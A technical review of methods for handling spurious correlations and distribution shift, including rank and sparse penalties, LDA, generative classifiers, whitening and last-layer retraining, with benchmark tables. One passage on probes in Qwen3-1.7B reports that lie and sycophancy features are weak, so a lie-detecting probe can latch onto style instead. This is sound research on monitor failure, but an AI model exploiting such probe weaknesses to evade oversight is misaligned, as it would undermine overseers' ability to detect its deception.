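As Shi and colleagues increased λ on DomainBed, the stable rank of the features fell steadily, while OOD accuracy first rose and then fell. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 12/9, or about 1.3, although the ordinary rank is 4. Without the penalty, the stable rank was about 50 on VLCS, which has 5 classes, and over 100 on DomainNet, which has 345.

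Their explanation is that a moderate penalty removes spurious features and a stronger one starts to remove invariant ones. The model with noisy invariant features predicts this when B becomes too small. *DivIL* (2025) raises the same concern about methods that force a network to use only features that are stable across environments. Too strong a constraint can discard useful detail in the invariant features along with the spurious correlations. But the accuracy curve alone can't show which features the nuclear norm removed, and a very strong penalty could also harm training in other ways.

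A later study by Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, suggests that the choice of λ can matter more than the method. They trained networks with the penalty at two strengths on four of the DomainBed data sets and averaged five runs. They also tested DiWA, which averages the weights of many trained networks, and their own method, ProjectionNet.

| Method | OfficeHome | PACS | Terra Incognita | VLCS |
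|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.4 | 85.2 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Nuclear norm, λ = 0.01 | 71.5 | 83.7 | 34.6 | 47.3 |
| Nuclear norm, λ = 0.1 | 72.2 | 85.5 | 48.6 | 80.0 |
| DiWA | 71.3 | 88.3 | 51.6 | 77.8 |
| ProjectionNet | 71.6 | 81.6 | 52.4 | 77.3 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty beat ERM on all four data sets, by 1.1 points on average. At λ = 0.01, it did far worse than ERM on two of them, even though a weak penalty should give results close to those with no penalty. On one VLCS domain, accuracy was 81% for both ERM and λ = 0.1, but 14% for λ = 0.01. Failed training runs seem a more likely cause than the loss of invariant features. One Terra Incognita site had exactly the same accuracy, 21.77%, at both strengths, which could happen if the networks predicted a single class for every picture.

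The two studies also found different penalty strengths (λ) to work. Shi and colleagues used 0.01 by default and searched between about 0.003 and 0.03. The value that worked for Zhong and colleagues lies outside that range. The training set-ups differed, and the penalty depends on the scale of the features and the batch size, so a value of λ may not carry over between set-ups.

More recent DomainBed results use networks with much broader pre-training. *Domain Generalization in CLIP via Learning with Diverse Text Prompts* (Wen et al., 2025) claims the best results on five DomainBed data sets. Its method starts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and uses text prompts to find and suppress features that vary between domains. The ResNet-50 results are therefore useful for comparing penalties on the same network, but they don't show the best accuracy now available.

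### When lower rank means more reliance on spurious features

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Shi and colleagues. They trained networks on coloured digits and varied the share of training images whose colour agreed with the label. As this share rose, the effective rank of the networks' features fell. Effective rank here is the entropy of the singular values, normalised to sum to one. It is highest when the singular values are all equal and zero when only one is non-zero. The effective rank also fell in the same way with small photographs in which the spurious feature was a type of image corruption.

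Next, they lowered the rank by adding a loss that is lower when features are more correlated with one another. As they gave this loss more weight, accuracy on minority test examples fell quickly, while accuracy on majority examples fell much less. In another test, they trained a second network to reconstruct the input images from the features. With the rank loss, the features kept the colour but lost the shape, so digits in reconstructed minority images were blurred and often changed to the digit that usually had that colour.

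Park and colleagues then use this failure to find likely minority examples. As in Just Train Twice, they select the training examples that the first network misclassifies and give them more weight when training a second network. In the next table, precision is the share of selected examples that are in the minority, and recall is the share of minority examples that the method selects.

| Data and method | Precision | Recall |
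|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ERM | 85.6% | 19.8% |
| Coloured digits, rank loss | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| Waterbirds, rank loss | 54.8% | 55.0% |

An ordinary network's training errors include few minority examples because the network memorises those examples and classifies them correctly. The low-rank network has less capacity to memorise, so its training errors are a better guide to which examples belong to the minority.

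Part of the conflict comes from the different penalties. Park and colleagues' loss directly rewards correlations between features, whereas the nuclear norm encourages them only indirectly. Shrinking every feature by the same factor, for example, lowers the nuclear norm but doesn't change the correlations. Park and colleagues' experiments therefore don't directly test Shi and colleagues' method.

Whether limiting the rank prevents the failure also depends on which features are strongest. In the linear theorem, every invariant feature is more strongly correlated with the label than any spurious one, so the invariant features survive a low limit. In the digit experiments with the rank loss, colour agreed with the label in 95% of training images and was much simpler to represent than shape, so a network that can represent only a few directions does better in training by keeping colour. This matches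 the example with one strong spurious feature, where a limit of B = 1 gave 10% accuracy.

Some networks end up using a single direction without any rank penalty. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study data in which one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary and the others need a curved one. They prove that, if training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer relies on the first feature alone, however many others could also classify the data perfectly. The proof holds whether or not that feature is invariant, so if it is the background, the network has the lowest possible rank and still relies entirely on a spurious feature.

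### Keeping many features instead

Morwani and colleagues respond by adding features. They train one network, remove from the data the directions it relies on, train another on what remains, and combine the two. The combined model was more robust to random noise added to images, though this doesn't test what happens when a correlation reverses.

Other researchers separate learning features from choosing among them. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) proposes starting from a network that already has many potentially useful features. It argues that penalties meant to enforce robustness are often too strong to optimise reliably or too weak to work, and that a good starting point eases this problem. Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, conclude that diversity is the main reason such methods do better than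 ERM on new distributions.

*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* trains a second network with a penalty for repeating the first network's features. Suppose the first network's features together give a loss of 0.10, and any informative feature alone gives at most 0.15. If the penalty for a repeat is above 0.05, the second network's total loss is lower with a new informative feature than with a repeated one. The penalty doesn't distinguish invariant features from spurious ones, so the method relies on a later stage to do that. This stage keeps the features fixed and trains a classifier to have similar losses in environments where the spurious correlation differs.

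The paper tests two versions of a coloured-digit dataset. In the usual version, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. In the other, shape predicts the label 90% of the time and colour 75% or 80%, depending on the environment. A tight rank limit would favour colour in the first version and shape in the second. Keeping both features removes the need to know which one predicts better, but the later stage then needs data from several known environments.

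Diversity can also help without that stage if the spurious features don't all change together. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* studies a method that averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The averaged network is often right on examples that the network gets wrong both before and after fine-tuning, and the paper attributes this to a greater variety of spurious features.

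The linear model suggests that such a benefit depends on whether the spurious correlations reverse independently or together. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of reversing in a new environment, independently of the others. A classifier that relies on one spurious feature is badly misled in 30% of environments. If it divides the same reliance equally among 100 features, they mislead it overall only when more than half of them reverse, which almost never happens. If all the correlations reverse at once, as Shi and colleagues assume, dividing the weight does not help.

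Zhong and colleagues argue against a strict choice between invariant and diverse features. In their model, some features have almost the same effect on the label in every environment. Others have effects that vary widely between environments but average to zero, and these features are the ones worth removing. Features in between still help, especially if a little labelled data from the new environment is available to adjust their weights. ProjectionNet, which tries to separate these kinds of feature, beat ERM by 4.5 points on Terra Incognita but was 3.6 points worse on PACS.

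More diversity does not always help either. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit et al.) examined methods that train several classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data. On the waterbird and OfficeHome images, using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 points. Training a larger number of different classifiers did not solve the problem. Features unrelated to the label may also interfere with the invariant ones, and how this interacts with diversity is not yet known.

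### Large learning rates, small networks and robustness

If a low rank can preserve either kind of feature, a compact network could be robust or fragile. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found a setting in which compactness and robustness occur together. They trained networks without an explicit ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They usually continued until the network classified every training example correctly. They measured compressibility by deleting between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons and checking how much accuracy remained.

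Larger learning rates made networks both more compressible and more accurate on test data that lacked the spurious correlation. This held for artificial data, coloured digits, and images that paired a simple digit with a harder one or a photograph. A larger pre-trained network showed the same pattern in worst-group accuracy on the blond-hair task. The learning rates were all below the values that made training unstable.

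In the proposed mechanism, a network tends to learn the spurious feature first, which makes it right on majority examples and wrong on minority ones. A large learning rate quickly increases the size of its scores, making it more confident in these early mistakes. Suppose the margin is k on every majority example and −k on every minority one, and the minority makes up 10% of the data. The minority then accounts for 32% of the total logistic loss at k = 1 and 99% at k = 5. As its share grows, training concentrates on the minority examples, and the resulting large updates can break the network's dependence on the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the network has more opportunity to keep that feature and memorise the minority examples.

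In line with this account, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks were more robust if minority examples had dominated the loss at some point in training. However, the evidence for the mechanism is correlational, because they varied the learning rate and only observed the losses. The finding also doesn't carry over directly to linear classifiers, where any constant step size eventually leads to the same maximum-margin direction on separable data.

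A large learning rate combined robustness with compressibility at least as well as ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties did, and using it together with them sometimes did better still. Because the experiments changed the learning rate rather than the number of features, they don't show that compressing a network makes it more robust. Both this study and that of Park and colleagues used coloured digits. In this study, a large learning rate led to compact networks that used the digits' shape. Park and colleagues used a loss that rewarded correlated features, and their low-rank networks relied on colour instead.

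## How do sparse penalties, generative classifiers, whitening and retraining compare?

We can train a linear classifier with an ℓ1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, instead of a fixed limit on the number of features. In the model of Shi and colleagues, we can work out exactly when this penalty gives the spurious features zero weight.

### Sparse penalties

Increasing the weight on an unused feature j slightly from zero lowers the average loss at the rate E[−ℓ′(m)z_j], where ℓ is the logistic loss and −ℓ′(m) is the factor 1/(1 + e^m) from the earlier sections. An ℓ2 penalty has zero slope at zero weight, so the classifier uses the feature if this rate is positive. An ℓ1 penalty rises at the rate λ as the weight increases from zero, so the classifier uses the feature only if the loss falls faster than λ.

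Suppose the classifier uses only the r invariant features, and let S be its margin. Each invariant feature k has a positive weight, so its rate must equal λ exactly. A spurious feature is independent of S, so its rate is γE[−ℓ′(S)]. Every spurious weight therefore stays at zero if

E[−ℓ′(S)z_k] ≥ γE[−ℓ′(S)].

This condition doesn't depend on the number of spurious features, because each one has to overcome the penalty on its own.

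Dividing both sides by E[−ℓ′(S)] turns the left-hand side into a weighted average of z_k that gives more weight to examples with low margins. The plain average of z_k is ½, and the weighted average is lower because examples with low margins tend to have low z_k. With 100 invariant features, each one has little effect on the margin, so the weighted average stays close to ½. With a single invariant feature, the low-margin examples are exactly those where that feature is near zero, so the weighted average can fall far below ½. The table gives the largest γ at which the spurious weights stay at zero.

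| λ | One invariant feature | 100 invariant features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.498 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.494 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.46 |

At r = 100 and γ = 0.4, the ℓ1 penalty excludes every spurious feature at any λ between about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ and 0.25, above which all the weights are zero. With 625 spurious features, the ℓ2-penalised classifier fails over almost all of that range.

These figures assume unlimited data. With 100 training examples, about four of the 625 spurious features would have a sample mean above ½ by chance, and some of them would probably get weight. With 1,000 examples, almost certainly none would. (Ng's bounds on sample size also favour ℓ1 when most features are irrelevant.)

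Like a rank limit, the penalty fails when a spurious feature is stronger than the invariant ones. In the earlier example with 20 noisy invariant features of mean 0.3 and one spurious feature of mean 0.4, any λ between about 0.12 and 0.2 puts weight only on the spurious feature, and accuracy after the reversal is 10%. At lower penalties, the invariant features also receive weight.

Whether a spurious feature gets weight also depends on its scale. Doubling the feature doubles its rate, so one with γ = 0.4 would then get weight. The penalty also can't separate features that are mixed within a single input.

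### Linear discriminant analysis

A generative classifier models how the inputs of each class are distributed, then chooses the class that makes a new input most probable. The oldest linear version is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a normal distribution with its own mean and a covariance matrix Σ shared by both classes. For two equally common classes, its weights are

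w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. If the features are independent given the label, each weight is the feature's mean difference divided by its variance within a class. A strong ℓ2 penalty uses the mean difference alone.

The division helps in Shi and colleagues' model because the invariant features vary less. An invariant z_j has mean ½ and variance 1/12, and a spurious one has mean γ and variance ⅓ − γ². LDA's weights are therefore proportional to 6 and 3γ/(1 − 3γ²). At γ = 0.4, an invariant feature gets 2.6 times the weight of a spurious one, compared with 1.25 times under a strong ℓ2 penalty. The mean test margin is proportional to

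r − (d − r)γ²/(1 − 3γ²),

which is negative only if d − r > r(1 − 3γ²)/γ². For the ℓ2 penalty, the threshold is r/(4γ²). At r = 100 and γ = 0.4, these thresholds are 325 and 156 spurious features. LDA can tolerate almost four times as many as the ℓ2 penalty when γ is small, but the advantage shrinks to nothing as γ approaches ½.

The next table gives OOD accuracy for r = 100 and γ = 0.4, again treating the margin as normally distributed. The ℓ1 column applies to any λ in the range above.

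| Spurious features | Strong ℓ2 penalty | LDA | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.6% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 325 | about 0 | about 50% | 100% |
| 400 | about 0 | 0.4% | 100% |

LDA therefore delays the collapse but does not prevent it, partly because it approximates the feature distributions as normal. In this model, a positive invariant feature has zero probability in the negative class, so a generative classifier that used the true distributions would never make a mistake, however many spurious features there were.

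Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared LDA with unpenalised logistic regression on data like those of Sagawa and colleagues. The invariant feature had the label y as its mean and a standard deviation of 0.15, small enough for this feature alone to classify the data perfectly. The spurious feature equalled B·y with probability 0.9 and −B·y otherwise, and there were 1,024 noise features. The two classifiers had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA did much better on the minority group. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to do the same.

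With σ raised to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in and out of distribution. Calculating the weights for unlimited data explains why. At σ = 0.15, the invariant feature contributes 20 times as much as the spurious feature to LDA's mean score on majority examples, whatever B is, but at σ = 0.6 it contributes only 1.25 times as much. LDA would then get 63% of minority examples right, compared with 84% for logistic regression. LDA relies too heavily on the spurious feature because it models this two-valued feature as normally distributed, which doubles the feature's weight.

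Li and colleagues also varied B and the variance of the noise features, with 32 training examples. Logistic regression did better both in and out of distribution when the noise was small. LDA did better on both when the noise was large, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise examples. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression often did better in distribution and LDA out of distribution.

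### Generative classifiers for images and text

The same approach works with neural networks. For images, Li and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and chose the class for which the model removed the noise most accurately. For text, they trained a language model with the class marked at the start of each passage, then chose the class that made a new passage most probable.

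They compared these classifiers with ERM, Just Train Twice and a version of last-layer retraining that balances the classes but not the groups. They trained the classifiers from scratch and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for the tissue slides, where it gives accuracy on slides from a new hospital. For the satellite images, the worst group is the region with the lowest accuracy on images from a later date.

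| Method | Birds | Hair | Tissue slides | Satellite images | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2 | 50.5 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 53.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 31.8 | 55.6 |
| Class-balanced retraining | 31.6 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 26.1 | 58.1 |
| Generative | 79.4 | 69.4 | 90.8 | 35.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first on every task, though by only half a point on hair. Its in-distribution accuracy was higher than ERM's on birds, tissue slides and satellite images, slightly lower on hair, and almost 11 points lower on comments.

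The large gain on birds depends partly on a weak baseline. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), ERM started from a network pre-trained on other photographs and reached 73.8% on the worst group. The generative classifier also got some help from pre-training, because it used images compressed by a pre-trained encoder. With a simpler encoder fitted only to the task's own pictures, its worst-group accuracy on birds fell to 61.7%, though its accuracy at the new hospital rose to 93.8%.

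The text experiment is better evidence that the training objective makes the difference, because Li and colleagues could keep the architecture the same. Training the model to predict the label from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to predict the text as well as the label, without giving it the class first, gave 35.4%. Training it to predict the text given the class gave 61.4%.

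Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier soon gets the majority examples right by using the spurious feature, after which those examples hardly affect training. In the comments task, the gradient from the majority group quickly fell towards zero for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one, which always has more of the text left to predict. However, generative classifiers are slow to make predictions. The image classifier tried 100 noise samples for each class, and they consider the method currently too slow to be practical.

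### Whitening

LDA corrects for the variances and correlations of the features while it fits the classifier. Whitening makes a similar correction beforehand. It subtracts each feature's mean, finds directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and divides the data along each direction by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1. Standardising gives each feature a variance of 1 but doesn't remove the correlations between features.

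In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study how whitening affects linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a neural network's internal features. As in ridge regression, an ℓ2 penalty on a probe favours high-variance directions, and whitening removes this preference.

In terms of the original features, whitening replaces ‖w‖² with the mean squared score. The whitened maximum-margin classifier therefore minimises the sum of the squared margins while keeping each margin at least 1, so it avoids margins larger than necessary. For centred data, an ℓ2 penalty after whitening is the same as spectral decoupling, one of the margin-control losses that Puli and colleagues tested.

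Whitening is also closely related to LDA. Under a strong ℓ2 penalty, a classifier's weights point along the difference between the class means. Taking that difference after whitening and converting it back to the original features gives the inverse of the total covariance matrix times the mean difference. With balanced classes, this points in the same direction as LDA's weights, because the total covariance differs from the within-class covariance only along the mean difference.

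In Shi and colleagues' model, whitening raises the threshold for a strong penalty from 156 to 325 spurious features. Standardising would not change the threshold, because every feature already has the same variance, ⅓.

This equivalence requires an invertible within-class covariance matrix, so it does not apply when there are more features than examples. Whitening then places the training examples at equal distances from one another. If the classes are also balanced, the maximum-margin classifier gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for its weights. Converted back to the original features, it is the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fits all the labels exactly, whereas the ordinary maximum-margin classifier may give some examples larger margins.

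### What whitening does to noise

Holstege and colleagues use the formula to analyse a model with one invariant feature, one spurious feature on a scale of B and many noise features. The first two have the same variance σ² before scaling. Let ρ be the share of majority examples minus the share of minority examples. As the numbers of noise features and examples grow in a fixed ratio above 1, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, divided by the invariant feature's, tends to

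ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²).

This ratio doesn't depend on B, so a spurious feature can no longer dominate just by being large. It is always below ρ, and so below 1. With a 90% majority, it is 0.02 when σ = 0.1 and 0.59 when σ = 1, so whitening is much less effective when the invariant feature is noisy.

The classifier still has to use the noise features to fit what remains. For σ = 0.1 and a 90% majority, the theorem implies that this adds a variance of about 0.01/(ψ − 1) to scores on new data, where ψ is the number of noise features per training example. With twice as many noise features as examples, the variance is only about 0.01, and new minority examples have a mean margin of 0.95. With only 1% more noise features than examples, the variance is close to 1, and accuracy on the minority falls to about 83%.

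This happens because some directions have almost no variance in the training sample, so whitening enlarges them enormously. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before dividing by them. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more noise features than examples, it still did much better than ordinary logistic regression.

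For real data, they fitted probes to networks already fine-tuned on three tasks: waterbirds, blond hair and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a language task that involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its spurious feature is a negation word such as "not". On waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and 23.6 points over standardising. It also helped on the hair task, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant.

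These comparisons average ten networks for each image task and five for the language task. They change only the preprocessing, so they are good evidence that the linear fit itself causes some of the reliance on spurious features. In a smaller test with a newer image network, standardising did about as well as whitening on the hair task.

Whitening removes the advantage of high-variance features, whether or not they are spurious. On MultiNLI, it shifted the probe towards lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and may even be needed for the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately shrink spurious directions, and whitening would undo this. Equalising the scales should help in the cow and camel problem with tiny animal coordinates, but it would do harm if the background were the tiny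 feature.

### Which of two correlated features does a probe learn?

Sometimes the training data contain no minority examples. If every passage in one class is Spanish code and every passage in the other is English prose, language and content predict the label equally well, and a probe could learn either.

A strongly penalised probe follows the mean difference between the classes. Let a be the change in the network's features from English to Spanish, and b the change from prose to code. If the two changes simply add up, the probe's weights are proportional to a + b. A passage of Spanish prose differs from the midpoint by half of a − b, so its score is proportional to

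(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The probe therefore labels the passage by its language if language changes the network's features more than code does. LDA and whitening instead compare a·Σ⁻¹a with b·Σ⁻¹b, so a different feature can determine the label.

Experiments with 37 features of text in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, fit this account. A single strength for each feature, estimated from the other pairs, predicted which of two features a probe would learn in 96.5% of pairs. For probes, strength closely followed the size of the change in the network's average activations. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A probe meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn a feature of style that happened to accompany lies in its training data.

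Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, but it hardly changed what the probes learned. Adding examples in which the two features disagreed also helped, and the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers did not check the code in detail, and they think their overall account is about 80% likely to be correct.

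### Retraining the last layer

If a network's features contain the right information but the final linear layer weights them badly, refitting that layer on better data should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this method, deep feature reweighting, in April 2022. They train a network by ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with groups of equal size, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

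They tested the premise on waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for networks trained on four versions of the data.

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Usual background 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Usual background every time | 38.4 | 94.0 |
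| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds against the wrong background recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned the birds' features, but the background outweighed them in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the linear models. The bottom row fits this explanation less well, because a network trained without any backgrounds had no spurious correlation to learn and still did badly when backgrounds appeared.

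These networks had been pre-trained on other photographs, which may have supplied many of the bird features. Without pre-training, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images that joined a simple spurious digit to a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer fitted to balanced data still did well when the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time, retraining came close to the best possible accuracy with every kind of picture.

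On standard benchmarks, retraining matched or beat the best methods of the time, with much less computation. Retraining on held-out data worked significantly better than retraining on the original training set. One likely reason is that the network has memorised some of its minority training examples, so its features make them easier to classify than new ones.

The linear theory explains why balanced data help so much. In Shi and colleagues' model, a spurious feature in balanced data has γ = 0. Giving that feature zero weight then satisfies the condition for the minimum, for any λ and any number of such features.

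However, retraining requires data balanced for every spurious feature that matters. With two classes and ten spurious features of two values each, there are 2,048 groups. Even with one spurious feature, the smallest group in the validation set of Holstege and colleagues' waterbird split had only 13 pictures, so a balanced sample without repeats could contain at most 52 across the four groups. The image network has 2,048 features, so a new layer trained on so few pictures can easily fit noise. Adding whitening to retraining further improved worst-group accuracy on waterbirds, but made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

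In *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (February 2022), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski independently reached a similar conclusion. They argued that ERM may already learn sufficient features and that the difficulty is fitting a robust linear predictor to them. According to their experiments, retraining only the last layer on a little data from the new distribution should give excellent accuracy.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' own method, DARE, is for cases without such data. It adjusts the features separately for each training domain so that the domains match, then fits one linear predictor to the adjusted features. If one camera makes every picture brighter, subtracting that camera's average would remove the difference. The fitting problem is convex, and they prove that the predictor is robust under their model of how domains differ. DARE matched or beat earlier methods on features from fine-tuned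 networks.

Last-layer retraining changes both the fit and the data, so its success shows that the needed features are present, but not that a better objective could have found them in the original data. DARE and whitening test the linear fit more directly because they keep the same training examples and change how the classifier uses them.

### When the features themselves are at fault

Later work questions whether the last layer always contains enough information for retraining to work. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the argument for retraining is that ERM learns the features well and independently of one another. Holstege and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that retraining is sometimes insufficient, though they also call last-layer methods remarkably effective.

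A network may discard an invariant feature before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fitted the new classifier to features selected from all the layers. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. In those cases the network had computed useful features that refitting the last layer alone could not recover.

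Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, raise a more basic objection, that good features on the training data are not enough for a network to generalise to new distributions. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the internal features of a "teacher" network that did generalise, and the student still failed.

One explanation for failure out of distribution is feature contamination, in which a network learns features that are uncorrelated with the label together with the predictive ones. An analysis of two-layer networks shows that gradient descent can cause this, so the harm doesn't require a spurious correlation.

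A single hidden unit shows how this can make retraining fail. Suppose its output is max(0, c + b), where c is the invariant feature, equal to the label (±1), and b is a background feature unrelated to the label. If b is ±0.5 in training, the output is 0.5 or 1.5 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, so the unit separates the classes perfectly. If b becomes ±3 at test, the output is 0 or 4 for the positive class and 0 or 2 for the negative class. Even a last layer fitted to the test data would then get at most 75% right, because the output is 0 for half of each class.

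These findings are compatible with the success of retraining on waterbirds. The waterbirds test pictures combine the same kinds of birds and backgrounds as the training pictures, so the network's features should still behave as they did in training. Zhang and colleagues consider shifts that change how the features behave. Shi and colleagues take a position in between, accepting that ERM learns the invariant features but arguing that it can mix them with features of the environment, and that training should prevent this mixing.

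### Assumptions, data needs and failures

| Method | What it assumes | Extra data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | Each spurious feature is weaker than the invariant ones, and the inputs don't mix them | None | It keeps a spurious feature that is stronger or on a larger scale |
| LDA | Invariant features vary little within each class | None | Enough weak spurious features still outweigh the invariant ones, and noisy invariant features lose their advantage |
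| Neural generative classifiers | Modelling the whole input brings in the invariant features | None | In-distribution accuracy can fall, and predictions are slow |
| Whitening | Spurious features have higher variance than invariant ones | None | It can enlarge noise, and doesn't help if the spurious feature has low variance |
| Last-layer retraining | The last layer contains the invariant features in a form that a linear classifier can separate | Held-out examples with equal groups | Features are missing or mixed, or the data are unbalanced for some other spurious feature |
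| DARE | The features are sufficient, and adjusting each domain can remove the differences | Training examples from several known domains | The features are insufficient, or the new domain differs in a way that the adjustment can't remove |
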